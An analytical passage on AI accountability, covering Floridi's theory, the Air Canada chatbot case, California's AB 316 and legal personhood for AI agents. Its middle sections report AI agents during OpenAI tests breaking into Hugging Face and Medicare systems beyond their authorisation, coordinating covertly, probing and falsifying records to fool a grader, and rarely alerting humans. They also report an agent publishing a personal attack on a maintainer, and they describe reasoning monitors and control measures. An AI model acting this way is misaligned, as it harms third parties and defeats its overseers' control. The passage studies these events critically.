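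Johnson and Miller (2008) go further in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. They treat the dispute about machine agency as a struggle over how people should interpret computers that behave independently, and deny that there is a true status to discover. Since the interpretation is up to us, they want people to describe computers in ways that keep them tethered to the people who create and deploy them. Moffatt's case was such a struggle. Rivers understood the airline to be describing the chatbot as a separate entity. He described it as part of a website, and the result followed from that description.

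In "Moral agency without responsibility?" (2020), the theologian Alexis Fritz and colleagues criticised Floridi, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek and even Johnson for making the behaviour of computers part of moral agency. They would reserve the words "agent" and "agency" for human beings and describe what a computer contributes in terms of causes and effects. This would make the airline's excuse harder to phrase, but a company could still say that its software caused the error, which was true in Moffatt's case.

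### Do designers ever stop being responsible?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that designers keep full responsibility for a program with a fixed control table. They then consider the case most favourable to Floridi and Sanders, an agent that can rewrite its whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, including special senses of learning and intentionality. They argue that its designer still has "strong moral responsibility" for it.

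If the change from "full" to "strong" is deliberate, Grodzinsky and colleagues allow that a designer's share of responsibility may shrink somewhat as the agent gains control over its own rules, but deny that it disappears. Floridi could accept that, since his definitions assign the machine no moral responsibility that would have to be taken from the designer's share.

Moffatt's case suggests that the focus on designers is too narrow. The evidence didn't show who designed the chatbot, and the tribunal didn't need to know. Floridi's worry about tracing one person among a program's many contributors did not arise, because Moffatt could immediately identify the accountable company from the name at the top of the page.

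### If a clerk had given the wrong answer

Suppose Moffatt had telephoned and a clerk had given the same wrong information about refunds. The clerk would clearly be a moral agent, and might be to blame for not checking the rule. Air Canada would still have owed the money, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

The best reply on Floridi's behalf is that if even a fully responsible clerk would not excuse the airline, a machine that is only the source of an error cannot excuse it either. People who think otherwise treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that any share the machine has reduces somebody else's. Keith Miller, a co-author of both 2008 papers, later led a group that wrote rules on moral responsibility for computing artefacts. In one of those rules, the group explicitly rejects this assumption, stating that responsibility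 for such artefacts is not a zero-sum game.

The airline's wording counted against it, because it placed the chatbot among its agents, servants and representatives, and companies usually have to answer for those. Comparing the chatbot to an outside contractor would have been a better argument, since outside firms supply many chatbots and the common law is much more reluctant to make a company pay for a contractor's carelessness. The tribunal ruled out that argument too when it called the chatbot part of the website. So the reply is sound about moral responsibility, but Johnson and Miller are right that the choice of description can have practical consequences.

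Floridi does give human beings duties that a machine cannot take over. *The Ethics of Information* describes the human being as *homo poieticus*, a maker whose power to create brings a duty to look after what she makes and the surroundings she releases it into. On this view, the airline should have made sure the chatbot's answers were true, because it put the chatbot where grieving customers would consult it.

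In more recent work Floridi uses "accountability" almost as Nissenbaum does. In 2019 he and Josh Cowls proposed five principles for AI. One of them, explicability, includes accountability, which they explained as an answer to the question of who is responsible for the way an AI system works. Floridi still accepts the idea of mindless agency, and in 2023 he described systems such as ChatGPT as agency without intelligence. But a reader who knows only the principles would not know that he had earlier used "accountable" for machines that nobody can blame.

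### When may people stop looking?

His remark that people can "stop the regress" of looking for a responsible individual is harder to reconcile with these duties. He means that they can stop once they accept that the source of an evil need not be a human being or a group of human beings. Air Canada reasoned in much the same way when it argued that the chatbot was the source of the wrong information, so Moffatt should not look for anyone else responsible.

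The decision suggests that the search would do better to stop at the party that must explain the harm and put it right, which here was the airline. Rivers blamed no individual and never asked which programmer, copywriter or manager was at fault, and Moffatt did not need him to. If Floridi means only that people can deal with a harm without finding a culprit, the case supports him. But the search still had to reach the airline. Floridi's definitions do not separate the search for somebody to blame from the search for somebody who must answer for the harm, because they have no term for answerability.

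This second search may be easier with large companies than critics suppose. The commentator Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people can identify problems with a big corporation's software, press the company to change and get the software reprogrammed, whereas individuals who do harm online often stay anonymous. Moffatt's evidence fits this view. A screenshot preserved the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal had no evidence of whether a representative Moffatt spoke to by telephone on the day of the booking had mentioned applying after travel.

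But it took Moffatt 15 months and a legal claim, made without a lawyer, to recover a few hundred dollars. Many passengers would have given up. Masley's argument also depends on a well-known company being behind the software, but an anonymous person can put a chatbot online too.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that if people release agents for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because they chose to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without practices that make a human decision-maker responsible. A legislature can require those practices.

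### California's answer

California passed a bill known as AB 316 in 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The bill met little resistance. Its sponsors were two groups concerned with children and social media, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and the Assembly first passed it by 70 votes to 1. After the Senate amended it, the Assembly approved the final version by 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law took effect on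 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts says that some AI developers had already tried the defence, and traces the idea behind the law to a 1979 IBM remark that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

IBM and Floridi use "accountable" in opposite ways, but the law is compatible with both. The legislature stopped companies from escaping liability on the grounds that a machine caused the harm autonomously, without denying that a machine can do so. This turns Floridi's reply to his critics into a rule of procedure. A court does not have to decide what autonomy is, because the defence fails however autonomous the machine was. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. It does not require the system to adapt, so it would cover many programs that are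 not agents in Floridi's sense.

The prohibition is narrow. The statute still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, it also allows evidence that other people or firms were partly at fault. If this law had applied to Moffatt's claim, Air Canada's position would have been roughly as follows.

| What the airline might argue | May it do so? |
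| --- | --- |
| The chatbot invented the refund rule on its own | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that it would give this answer | Yes |
| The firm that supplied the chatbot was partly at fault | Yes |
| Moffatt would have flown at the full fare anyway | Yes |

The airline would still have had to prove whichever argument it chose, and Rivers's findings suggest that it would have struggled. But the first two arguments are similar. A company that is not allowed to argue that the machine acted by itself may still be able to argue that it could not have known what the machine would do, as Matthias argues on behalf of the makers of learning machines. Courts will have to decide when the second argument merely restates the first.

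The law does not make anyone liable without fault either. According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the amended bill, California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff who relies on that rule still has to show carelessness, whereas the new European directive requires only that the product be defective.

How much AB 316 achieves will therefore depend largely on what courts expect companies to foresee. The developer of a chatbot for teenagers can hardly claim that nobody imagined it might encourage self-harm, because Krell publicly named that danger when the bill became law. A developer whose product causes a new kind of harm will have a much stronger defense, and the first family to suffer that harm may receive no compensation.

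## The 2026 breaches by OpenAI's agents: what was done and who answered

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to explain a break-in by its AI agents. During tests of how well its models could attack software, the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. An agent here is a single run of a model that works through a task on its own, using tools. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

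According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

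Many of the test tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Stuck agents looked for another way to pass. They expected a grader to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack gained nothing for the many agents that already had a passing answer.

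The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The other breach happened earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI said the agent had not reached personal health records.

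### What OpenAI did to its models

Floridi's three steps (monitoring and modification, disconnection, deletion) cover much of what OpenAI did next, but OpenAI applied several of its measures to models that had not taken part in the attack.

| Measure | What it applied to | Nearest of the three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantining the weights | The research model behind most of the attack | Disconnection |
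| Stopping test runs | Agents still working on the same tests | Deletion, if a single run counts as an agent |
| Pausing runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The most advanced models in OpenAI's research clusters | Disconnection, for a time |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The latest models intended for release | None |
| Monitoring recorded reasoning | Tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring |
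| Training agents to stop safely and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Later models | Modification |
| Shelving a release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Disconnection from the public |

Disconnection best describes what OpenAI did to the research model. The company told the investigators that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, which its own researchers can no longer use. Its published accounts do not mention deleting the weights. The only thing its engineers wiped was an earlier message board, when they rebuilt a server after an outage in early July. They did not understand what the board was for, and the wipe destroyed part of the evidence without stopping the agents, which set up another board within days.

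About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI did not quarantine it, and Wijk and colleagues even used it to read the records of the attack. This would be hard to defend if being the source of a harm were enough reason to disconnect a model. OpenAI presumably kept it available because its products run with safeguards that it had left off in the tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

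Floridi lets observers choose their level of abstraction, so he can accommodate this by counting the safeguards as part of the agent. The model may then be within its tolerance with the safeguards and outside it without them. But a person chose to run the tests without the safeguards, so on this description the product is not at fault and the harm traces back to the company.

The pause in training does not fit Floridi's scheme at all. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways engineers modify a model, so stopping it postponed the first of his steps. The pause was also only partly a response to the attack. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also worried about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack but seemed able to do worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*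 (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what it might do. In Floridi's scheme, an agent becomes bad by exceeding a tolerance, and there is no category for one that has stayed within its tolerance but could do great damage by exceeding it once.

OpenAI resumed work gradually. It says it soon restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then examined each research workload to decide whether it could safely restart. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

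In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. If so, it combined two of Floridi's steps by keeping the model from the public while its engineers kept modifying it.

OpenAI had software that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, but did not run it on the tests in July. The company says the monitors it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then it had studied the attack, so this estimate is weaker evidence of what the monitors it had in early July would have caught.

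Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive the most serious type of alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule resembles the antivirus program that quarantines a suspicious file and lets the user restore it later. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

Floridi's account of modification assumes that engineers correct the agent that did the harm. OpenAI locked that model away and is changing its successors instead. Its new training rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and for asking or stopping, rather than trying ever more questionable methods. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also promises a centralised process for handling incidents. Floridi's list includes no such change to how staff work, although the July failures were partly failures of staff.

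### Who answered for the breaches

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with the outage in July did not understand what this meant, and on 7 July OpenAI approved restarting its experiments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier.

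Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, but people at OpenAI had seen the same kind of conduct about six weeks before. Those earlier sightings weaken the excuse that Matthias offers to the makers of learning machines. An agent opened the Medicare files about three weeks after the first sightings. The people who knew about this conduct were apparently not the people who restarted the tests. Each group may have a partial excuse, but the company has much less of one, because it was supposed to bring the two groups together.

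When OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", it also admitted that the incident should never have happened and that it had left its safeguards off. Without those admissions, the description could have been the start of a defence that blamed the software.

OpenAI answered to outsiders in two quite different settings. The first was the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI defined the dates they could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and could remove any non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe what was missing, and a statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigators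 took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The report is much more informative than a press release, but OpenAI had a large say in which questions it had to answer.

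The second setting was an Australian parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where the committee chose its own questions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began by apologising. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to attend. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had delayed reporting because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to report partial information.

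When asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he conceded this was a mistake. Kwon was answerable in the ordinary sense, because he could give reasons for decisions that he may not have made himself. The committee did not need to find someone to blame or know which employee had sent the email.

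It also depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not written. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is reviewing old tests back to November 2025, and says its models are helping to search about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of over $500,000 a day. It told the New South Wales government about a further hack within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering a law to make such reports compulsory, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one.

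Australia has also set up a task force and is considering whether the breach broke its laws. Computer-crime laws generally punish somebody who knowingly gains access without permission, and it is not obvious who at OpenAI that would be. So there may be a culpability gap even though the company has apologised. In the United States, a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office links recent security incidents with calls for new controls and discusses an AI Kill Switch Act. Judging by its name, the Act may correspond to the second of Floridi's steps.

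### Leaving a record and giving an account

The committee could question Kwon, but not the agent that had opened the files. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider what a program would need to answer such questions itself. They divide accountability into three phases, following the public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. Someone gives information about what she did, she takes questions from the people entitled to an answer, and they reach a judgement, which may include a sanction.

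A program that might have to answer for its actions must keep what Cranefield and Oren call a trace, a record of the circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. But the whole trace is rarely a good answer, because people don't have time to read it. An account should contain what matters to the person who asked, and she can ask for more.

Their example is an imaginary earthquake relief operation in which a delivery robot arrives hours late. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map before setting out. The robot replies that it may do so only when its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then shortens the limit to one hour. She would not have learned the reason so quickly, if at all, from the log of the robot's movements.

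OpenAI's agents left extensive records of what they did but gave no account of it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for anyone to read in full. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis containing errors, some of which the investigators missed for a while. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had disconnected it and locked it away, which preserved the evidence but ruled out the second phase, questioning. Questioning might not have helped much anyway, since a new run of the model would have had no memory of July and could only have commented on the records like any other reader.

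The records can also be interpreted in different ways. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol found that 97 of them were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30, though the investigators did not check these classifications closely. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the grader. OpenAI's own summary also discusses the grader but calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. Stealing answers and trying to fool the grader are different offences, and a person under investigation could be asked which she intended.

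In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had deliberately falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests of a technique apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than people. Even so, they are awkward for Cranefield and Oren, who expect a rational agent to work harder at a task if it may face sanctions for failing. The agents in July expected something to judge their work, and many responded by trying to change the evidence. Cranefield and Oren could reply that a grader that asks no questions is a poor example of accountability. But if a machine must answer for its conduct, its record also needs to be kept somewhere the machine cannot alter it.

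The agents answered to one another. They apologised on the board for false alarms, and some asked permission before doing things that might affect the rest, though others ignored requests to wait. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. But when the investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, they found only three to six, and none of them had done so. One noted that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one. So some elements of answerability were present, but the agents answered to a group that had no right to authorise the attack.

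### What the recorded reasoning shows about intention

Floridi withholds responsibility from machines because they lack the right intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions. When he and Sanders wrote in 2004, mail filters left no written reasoning that might suggest they had such states. Current models often work through a problem in writing before acting, and Wijk and colleagues could read this text, known as a chain of thought.

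On their reading, the agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but concluded that it should continue, since the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". If a person had written this in her diary, a court would treat it as strong evidence that she knew what she was doing. The agents also met Dennett's test for an intentional system, because ascribing beliefs and aims to them was the only practical way to explain what they did.

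The agents' recorded reasoning may also be more candid than a chatbot's apology. The agents worked hard to alter the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. The investigators are unsure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this reasoning, so the models have had little chance to learn to disguise it.

Others thought the agents had no guilty mind. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The excerpts from the agents' reasoning published in August make that claim hard to defend. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said more cautiously that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be true, but a person can intend to trespass without meaning any harm, as when she climbs into a stranger's garden to win a bet.

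A better objection is that models learn to write from human writing, so a model may write what a conscientious person would write without this affecting what it does. Expressions of ethical concern only rarely limited the agents' conduct. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A sceptic would say that the agent's words followed whatever text had arrived last. Someone who believes the agent had intentions would reply that people also give in to their peers, and that a few agents wrote that they would not take part and kept to that.

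Reading more transcripts is unlikely to settle this, because both sides expect to find the same words. Researchers might learn more by removing or reversing the ethical remarks in the recorded reasoning and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. They would also need better samples than the public has. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty excerpts word for word, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected much of what they read, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

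The uncertainty matters for Floridi's definitions, which do not specify which intentional states are the right ones. If it is enough to recognise that an act is out of bounds and decide to do it anyway, some of the agents in July come close to being responsible as well as accountable, and Floridi would need another reason to call blaming them ridiculous. Strawson, Himma and Véliz each offer one: Strawson ties blame to good or ill will, Himma to pride and shame, and Véliz to the capacity to feel. The transcripts are fairly good evidence that the agents registered the limits of their task, but poor evidence of anything that would make resentment fitting. Although they contain exclamations of excitement and talk of helping peers, they cannot show that the agents felt anything.

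Anyone who wanted to blame the agents would have to decide which ones. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined the attack, and a few agents declined. Nearly all the agents ran on the same weights, which OpenAI then locked away. This is sensible as maintenance, because a run that refused in July might join in next time, but it would be indefensible as punishment, because it treats the agents that refused in the same way as those that took part.

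## Legal personhood for AI: giving a machine something to lose

OpenAI owned its research model, so it could lock the model away without a court's permission. Floridi's censure doesn't need a court either. A legal sanction takes away something the offender had a right to keep, such as money, a licence or liberty. A machine has no such rights, so a court could not take anything from it as a punishment.

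Courts can fine a corporation, even though it has no mind, because the law treats it as a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If a legislature gave a machine that status and some money, a court could order the machine to pay for harm without deciding whether it was to blame.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) brought this idea to wide attention. In the resolution, which was not a law, the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on liability for robots. It wanted the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots a status "in the long run" as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

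Like Matthias, the Parliament thought that existing rules would fail once robots learned from their own experience. But its other options did not require robots to be legal persons. They included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. Each robot would have a number in a public register, where anyone dealing with it could look up who had paid into its fund and how much the fund would cover.

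The resolution was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It held that, for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It proposed that a robot's trainer should bear more responsibility the longer the training and the greater the robot's capacity to learn, whereas Matthias thought that learning reduced the maker's responsibility. The Parliament weakened this proposal by warning against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot picks up by itself. Its definition of a smart robot required some physical support but made learning from experience optional, so it fits a robot dog better than the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

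In April 2018 more than 150 experts wrote to the European Commission to oppose electronic personhood, which they called "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). They argued that if the law modelled robots on human beings, robots might acquire human rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. They also argued that the model of a company would not work, because a company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it (UP' Magazine). MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) adds the objection that personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), the signatories also believed that people were overestimating what robots could do.

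The human rights argument against legal personhood for AI is weak, because a legislature can let something hold money and pay damages without giving it a right to privacy or a family life. The argument about companies is better. A fine changes what a company does because its managers and shareholders mind losing money, and a robot with its own account may have nobody in that position.

By October 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea of legal personality for AI. It adopted three resolutions on AI that month, and the one on intellectual property specifies that AI should not have legal personality (Lexgo, *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*). For harm, the Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems (CMS, *Regulating high-risk AI*). Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality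 to AI*, thought the refusal was a mistake. But European law has continued to refuse AI legal personality, and the new directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable rather than their software.

### A bundle that lawmakers can split

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for its own purposes. It argues that lawmakers can assign these separately, an idea taken from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. Similarly, a machine could be open to sanctions without being able to vote. The paper therefore rejects the assumption of the letter's signatories that a robot would have to be a person in the way that a human being or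 a company is.

On this view, people need only ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give a machine, not whether it is conscious. This avoids the objections of Himma and Véliz, who both think accountability requires some kind of inner life. But Leibo and colleagues go too far when they include culpability among the things a machine could have without consciousness, because a legislature can make a machine liable but has no power over whether it deserves blame.

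Two precedents for AI personhood are ships in maritime law and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A court can arrest a ship and, if the owner does not appear to defend it, sell the ship to pay whoever it harmed. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The rule exists because ships can do enormous damage while their owners stay abroad or hide behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. The ship has obligations to others, whereas the river is mainly owed obligations, so each has a different part of the bundle of rights and obligations that makes up legal personhood.

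Leibo and colleagues want AI agents with no traceable owner to be treated like ships, which a court can arrest. But arresting a ship helps the victim because the ship is valuable and its owner cannot quickly replace it. A program may be worth nothing to a buyer who can download the same code for free. The agent must therefore own something else if a court is to have anything to seize or sell.

Roman law suggests one way to give a machine something to lose. A master could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of that fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", a registered deposit or insurance policy that an AI agent must have before it trades. The Roman version protected the master as well as the slave's customers, since it limited his losses.

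### An agent that nobody owns

Suppose a program arranges refrigerated transport for flower growers. It collects fees, pays for its own server and has kept running for the two years since its creator died. One week it books cheaper lorries without refrigeration. The growers lose $100,000 in total, and one of them loses $40,000 of that. She might have three remedies.

| Remedy | What the grower receives | What she can find out | Protection for other customers |
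| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody deletes the agent | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone saves the records first | Good, if no copy survives |
| The agent has a locked deposit of $25,000 | $10,000 | Whatever the records show | None, unless a registrar also suspends the agent |
| A company is strictly liable | $40,000, if the company can pay | What the company discovers and is willing or obliged to tell her | Depends on whether the company fixes or stops the agent |

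Deleting the agent does nothing for her, and may leave her worse off if it would have kept earning money that a court could have seized. The deposit covers only a quarter of her loss because all the growers share it. A strictly liable company would pay in full, but the creator is dead, so the law would have to hold someone else liable.

The obvious candidate to pay is the firm that rents out the server. It accepted a customer's money without knowing who was behind the account, though making it pay may look unfair because it did not book the lorries. If it hosted 1,000 such agents and together they caused one loss of this size a year, it could recover the cost by charging each of them $100 a year. It would probably also start asking its customers for a name and a deposit. If the firm were in a country that ignores the judgment, it would pay nothing, and the grower could get at most $10,000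 from a deposit.

Leibo and colleagues consider requiring every agent to have a responsible human or company, but conclude that this would not be enough. Owners die or hide, and those who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Strict liability removes most of that defense, and California's AB 316 already bars one form of it. The case for giving the agent itself a legal status therefore depends on situations where the owner cannot be found. Leibo and colleagues expect these to be common but do not show that they are.

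The deposit might also affect how the agent behaves. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein, who argued in 2024 that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so the law cannot deter them. If the agent saves $5,000 by choosing the cheaper lorries, and its customers can prove the fault one time in four, the saving is worth the risk unless a proven fault would cost the agent more than $20,000. With a deposit of $25,000 at stake, the expected loss is $6,250, so an agent that weighed the figures would pay for refrigeration. It could do so without fearing the loss, just as a chess program can protect its queen without fear.

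The deposit compensates the grower whether or not the agent can calculate, but it deters the agent only if the prospect of losing money affects its choices. Schmitz and Bryson's objection applies here, since anyone who can alter the agent can remove that effect. The objection is weaker against an ownerless agent, because nobody is left to alter it, and an agent that must pay for its own server has a continuing reason to keep its money. But some agents can edit the instructions that govern their own behaviour, so they might remove the effect themselves.

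### Starting again under another name

A person who loses her licence cannot easily become somebody else, because she has a face, a family and a record. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction" and point out that software has almost none. A sanctioned agent can copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on, much as the directors of a failed firm sometimes set up a "phoenix company" that does the same business without the debts.

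If the flower agent could move its money to a copy before a court acted, and register the copy for $100, being caught would cost it only $100. With a one in four chance of being caught, the expected penalty would fall from $6,250 to $25, which would ruin the deterrent. A deposit that the agent cannot withdraw would still deter it, because it would lose the money whatever name it used afterwards and would have to deposit another $25,000 before it could trade again. The agent could still escape a bad reputation, because the copy would have a clean record.

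Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to give AI agents something to lose. In their individualist design, each agent has a permanent, non-transferable identifier, and a registrar checks who operates it and what code it runs. If it causes harm, it forfeits its deposit and loses its registration, while similar agents that did nothing wrong continue as before. In the relational design, an agent can operate only as part of a network, for instance under a supervising agent and within an organisation. When it causes harm, its supervisor may also lose some powers, its peers may go on probation, and the agents it creates inherit its bad reputation.

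The relational design handles copying better because a copy starts with its parent's record. Treating a person's children this way would be unjust, but it seems less objectionable for programs that share nearly all their code, since a fault in one may well be present in the others. In the individualist design, the registrar has to recognise that a program is a copy, which is difficult if someone has changed the code slightly.

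In both designs, the companies that supply the underlying language models would do most of the enforcement. Training these models is expensive, so the suppliers are few and known. They could refuse to serve any agent without a valid registration. But an agent that runs on a model anyone can download does not need a supplier's permission. For these agents, Leibo and colleagues mention outlawry, the medieval practice of withdrawing the law's protection from an offender. Other agents and businesses would refuse to deal with the outlaw, and the rules might allow them to seize its assets.

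Agents that were anonymous from the start pose a further difficulty, because somebody has to apply for registration and pay the deposit, and a person who wants to hide will do neither. Registration would help the flower growers if the creator had registered the agent before he died. It would do much less about an agent that a fraudster released through a chain of shell companies, although a careful customer could at least see that it was unregistered. Leibo and colleagues also worry that people in poverty might sell their identities to agents that need a human's credentials.

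### Can a machine be sanctioned?

The proposal assumes that a machine can face a sanction in some useful sense. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that better rules cannot fix some failures of accountability, because nobody in the situation can be held to account. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up nine categories of conditions under which this happens. One is "sanction incapacity", which covers actors that a court cannot sue, fine or imprison. Another is "moral incapacity", the inability to understand or experience consequences.

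Nguyen and colleagues say that sanctions logically cannot work on an AI system, because it lacks the moral capacity to take them in. One interviewee compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog. This reasoning holds for sanctions meant to teach or shame an offender, but not for the seizure of property, which is the sanction the flower growers want. A ship has no moral capacity either, and courts have arrested ships for centuries.

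They also treat a machine's lack of legal personhood as part of the problem, although a legislature could grant it that status. The grower could then recover some money from the agent, but the agent still could not justify its choice of lorries to her or feel remorse about it. Like Cranefield and Oren, Nguyen and colleagues think accountability also involves explaining one's conduct and answering questions about it, and a deposit would not enable the agent to do either.

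Where accountability is impossible in this sense, they say, governments can only move it elsewhere, for example by making humans liable regardless of fault, or contain the risk, for example by restricting the use of such systems. They disagree with Leibo and colleagues about who should be liable, but both groups accept that the law may have to assign liability without finding fault.

Nguyen and colleagues apply their categories to a real case. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer who maintains matplotlib rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts under a human-sounding identity, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. It later posted an apology and immediately went on offering code to other projects. Nguyen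 and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions on their checklist in this case, though they chose an extreme example and relied on three public sources.

If the agent had had to be registered, the volunteer could have learned within a day where to send a complaint, and a deposit might have paid him something for the damage to his reputation. But during that week he lacked the operator's name, which a register of operators would have supplied without making the agent a person.

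### The liability shield

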